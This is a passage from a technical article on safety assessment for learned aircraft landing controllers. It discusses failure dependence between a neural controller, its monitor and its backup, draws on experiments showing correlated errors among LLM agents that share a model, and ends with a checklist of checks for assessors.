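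The authors acknowledge that they tried only one replacement model from each vendor, and that a replacement changes the agent's ability as well as its weaknesses. They also acknowledge choosing the log odds ratio after seeing the data, although the measure they had registered leads to the same conclusion about sharing a model. The result is strong evidence against checking a model with a second copy of itself, but much weaker evidence that vendors never matter.

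### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

If an assessor knows only the separate failure probabilities, the Fréchet bounds give the full range of possible answers:

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \le \Pr(\text{both fail}) \le \min(a,b).$$

When a component has a backup, the upper bound on the probability that both fail is the failure probability of the more reliable one. The FAA similarly gives an applicant no credit for a design that takes two failures to fail unless someone has shown that those failures are independent.

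For components in series, the corresponding lower bound on the probability of success is one minus the sum of the failure probabilities, or zero if that is negative. Bhardwaj and colleagues object that this bound is often useless, because it is zero for four agents that each succeed 75% of the time. This is a problem for unreliable agents but not for aircraft equipment. If four components each fail once in a million uses, the probability that any of them fails is at most four in a million, which is almost exactly the result of multiplying their success probabilities and subtracting from one.

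Measuring how often groups of agents succeed together can tighten the bound. Four agents have 16 possible patterns of success and failure, each with an unknown probability. The measured rates limit what those probabilities can be, and a standard optimisation method finds the lowest chance of all four succeeding that is consistent with those limits. In 717 missions with four identical agents, all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. Success rates for single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of only 24.6% at 95% confidence, and adding the rates for groups of three raised it to 41.2%.

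Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence gives tighter bounds but can fail badly. The researchers simulated three components whose individual and pairwise success rates matched such a model exactly, but the chance that all three worked was 33.0%, not the 39.2% the model predicted. A lower bound that should have been correct 95% of the time was correct in 36% of runs with 250 missions and in only 1% of runs with 2,000, because more data narrowed the uncertainty around the model's incorrect estimate.

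The safer method does not solve the approach problem, because it needs data on joint failures. Supporting a limit of $10^{-9}$ with such data again takes 3 billion trials.

### How far the agent results apply to controllers

The effect goes in the same direction here, and it is stronger for identical networks given the same input, which lack the language agents' separate roles and randomness.

The size of this effect does not carry over to systems with much lower failure probabilities. Joint failures in the same-model pair were about 2.5 times as common as under independence, which is close to the maximum possible. The ratio cannot exceed one divided by the larger of the two failure probabilities. The larger one here was 39%, so the limit was about 2.6. At a failure probability of $10^{-5}$, the limit is 100,000.

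In a smaller test, the ratio of observed to expected joint failures rose as failures became rarer. When Grok 4.5 was the first agent, it failed on 1.7% of missions and the second agent failed on 5.9%. If these failures were independent, we would expect about two joint failures in 1,901 missions, but there were 33, or 17 times as many. The first agent may have passed on some of these mistakes to the second, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

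A study by McDonnell and colleagues (2026), which Bhardwaj and colleagues summarise, may be a closer comparison for controllers. It used three conventional learning methods to classify computer intrusions and hospital readmissions. The methods' joint error rate was 3.5 times what independence predicts, and 57% of errors occurred when the methods agreed, so using different algorithms does not guarantee different mistakes.

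The monitor in the approach design is a short conventional program, so it shares no weights with the network. The two may share sensors, runway data and weather, but the agent experiments did not vary any of these. The experimental results apply most directly to designs in which a second network checks the first.

### The approach example with a shared cause

Let $s$ be the share of excursions whose cause also blinds the monitor. The sum for the approach controller becomes

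$$\text{unrecovered excursions per hour} \approx E\,[s + (1-s)(m+b)].$$

The first and third rows below are the two designs that just met the limit when failures were independent.

| Excursions per hour | Missed detections plus backup failures | Share with a common cause | Unrecovered per hour | Compared with the $10^{-9}$ limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-6}$ | None | $10^{-9}$ | Just meets it |
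| $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 1% | $10^{-5}$ | 10,000 times too high |
| $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ | None | $10^{-9}$ | Just meets it |
| $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 1% | $10^{-7}$ | 100 times too high |
| $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 0.01% | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | Twice too high, but within the FAA's factor of three |

With a 1% share, the first design would have about 240 unrecovered excursions over the fleet's life instead of a 2% chance of one. The excellent figures for its monitor and backup barely affect this total, because they apply only to the other 99% of excursions. The second design is affected less because its controller leaves the path less often.

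If testers created the excursions by feeding in false steering commands in clear light, the 60,000 failure-free trials that the second design needs for its monitor would not reveal the problem, because none of those excursions would have the shared cause. Testers would need about 30,000 natural excursions to show that fewer than one in 10,000 blinds the monitor. At one excursion per 100,000 approaches, that means 3 billion approaches, the same impossible amount of testing that the monitor was supposed to avoid.

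The applicant therefore has to keep $s$ small by design, and the obvious step is to have the monitor find its position from a radio beam, which glare does not affect, instead of from the camera. Glare and beam distortion may still be indirectly linked. Large aircraft near the transmitter can distort the beam, and airports keep the area around it clear mainly in poor weather. Glare from low sun occurs in good weather, when the area is often not kept clear. In 2011 a Boeing 777 ran off the runway at Munich during an automatic landing after a departing aircraft disturbed the beam, in weather that did not require the airport to protect the beam. Glare and distortion could coincide more often than their separate frequencies suggest, which would make Littlewood and Miller's covariance positive.

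If the monitor and the backup share the radio receiver, the backup needs at least one check on its position from another source. Otherwise, a single false radio reading could make the monitor take control from a healthy network and then make the backup steer to the wrong place, with catastrophic results. During a genuine excursion, sharing the receiver does no extra harm because the monitor and the backup are in series.

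### Checks an assessor can make

1. Find every multiplication in the fault tree and ask for the reason behind it. The FAA lists fault independence among the assumptions that applicants must justify.

2. Replace each product of failure probabilities with the smaller of the two. If the design still meets its target, it needs no independence argument. If it doesn't, the gap shows how much depends on independence. For the second approach design, treating an excursion and the failure to recover from it as one event raises the rate from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$ per hour.

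3. Trace what each component depends on, starting with sensors, power, clocks and runway coordinates. The search should extend to requirements, training data and simulators. If a survey error puts the runway 15 m from its true position in a database that both the network's training and the monitor use, separate sensors may not expose it.

4. Replay every known failure of the learned controller with the monitor and backup running, using sensor data recorded in the same conditions. Random tests seldom contain such cases, so developers should also search for inputs that defeat the network and recreate those conditions for the monitor's sensors. One shared failure among 100 replays would suggest a common-cause share far above 0.01%, though cases found by deliberate search do not give a true frequency.

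5. If a second network checks the first, measure how much the pair really gains. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines redundancy effectiveness as the fraction of the gain expected under independence that majority voting achieves. In an illustration by Bhardwaj and colleagues, three agents each succeed 61% of the time. Independent voting would raise this to 66%, but with failures as closely associated as those they measured, it reaches only about 63%, so the effectiveness is roughly 40%.

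6. Record every takeover in service, with its cause. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a certificate that remains statistically valid however often people look at the accumulating results. It saves no trials, since supporting a 99.99% recovery rate still takes about 30,000 successes in a row. Nor does it withdraw itself, and in one test it remained in force through 340 consecutive failures. Operators therefore need a separate alarm. The fleet would have only about 240 excursions in its life at one per 100,000 approaches. If the common-cause share were really 0.01%, there would be about a 2% chance of seeing even one that blinded the monitor, so a single case would be reason enough to suspend the controller.
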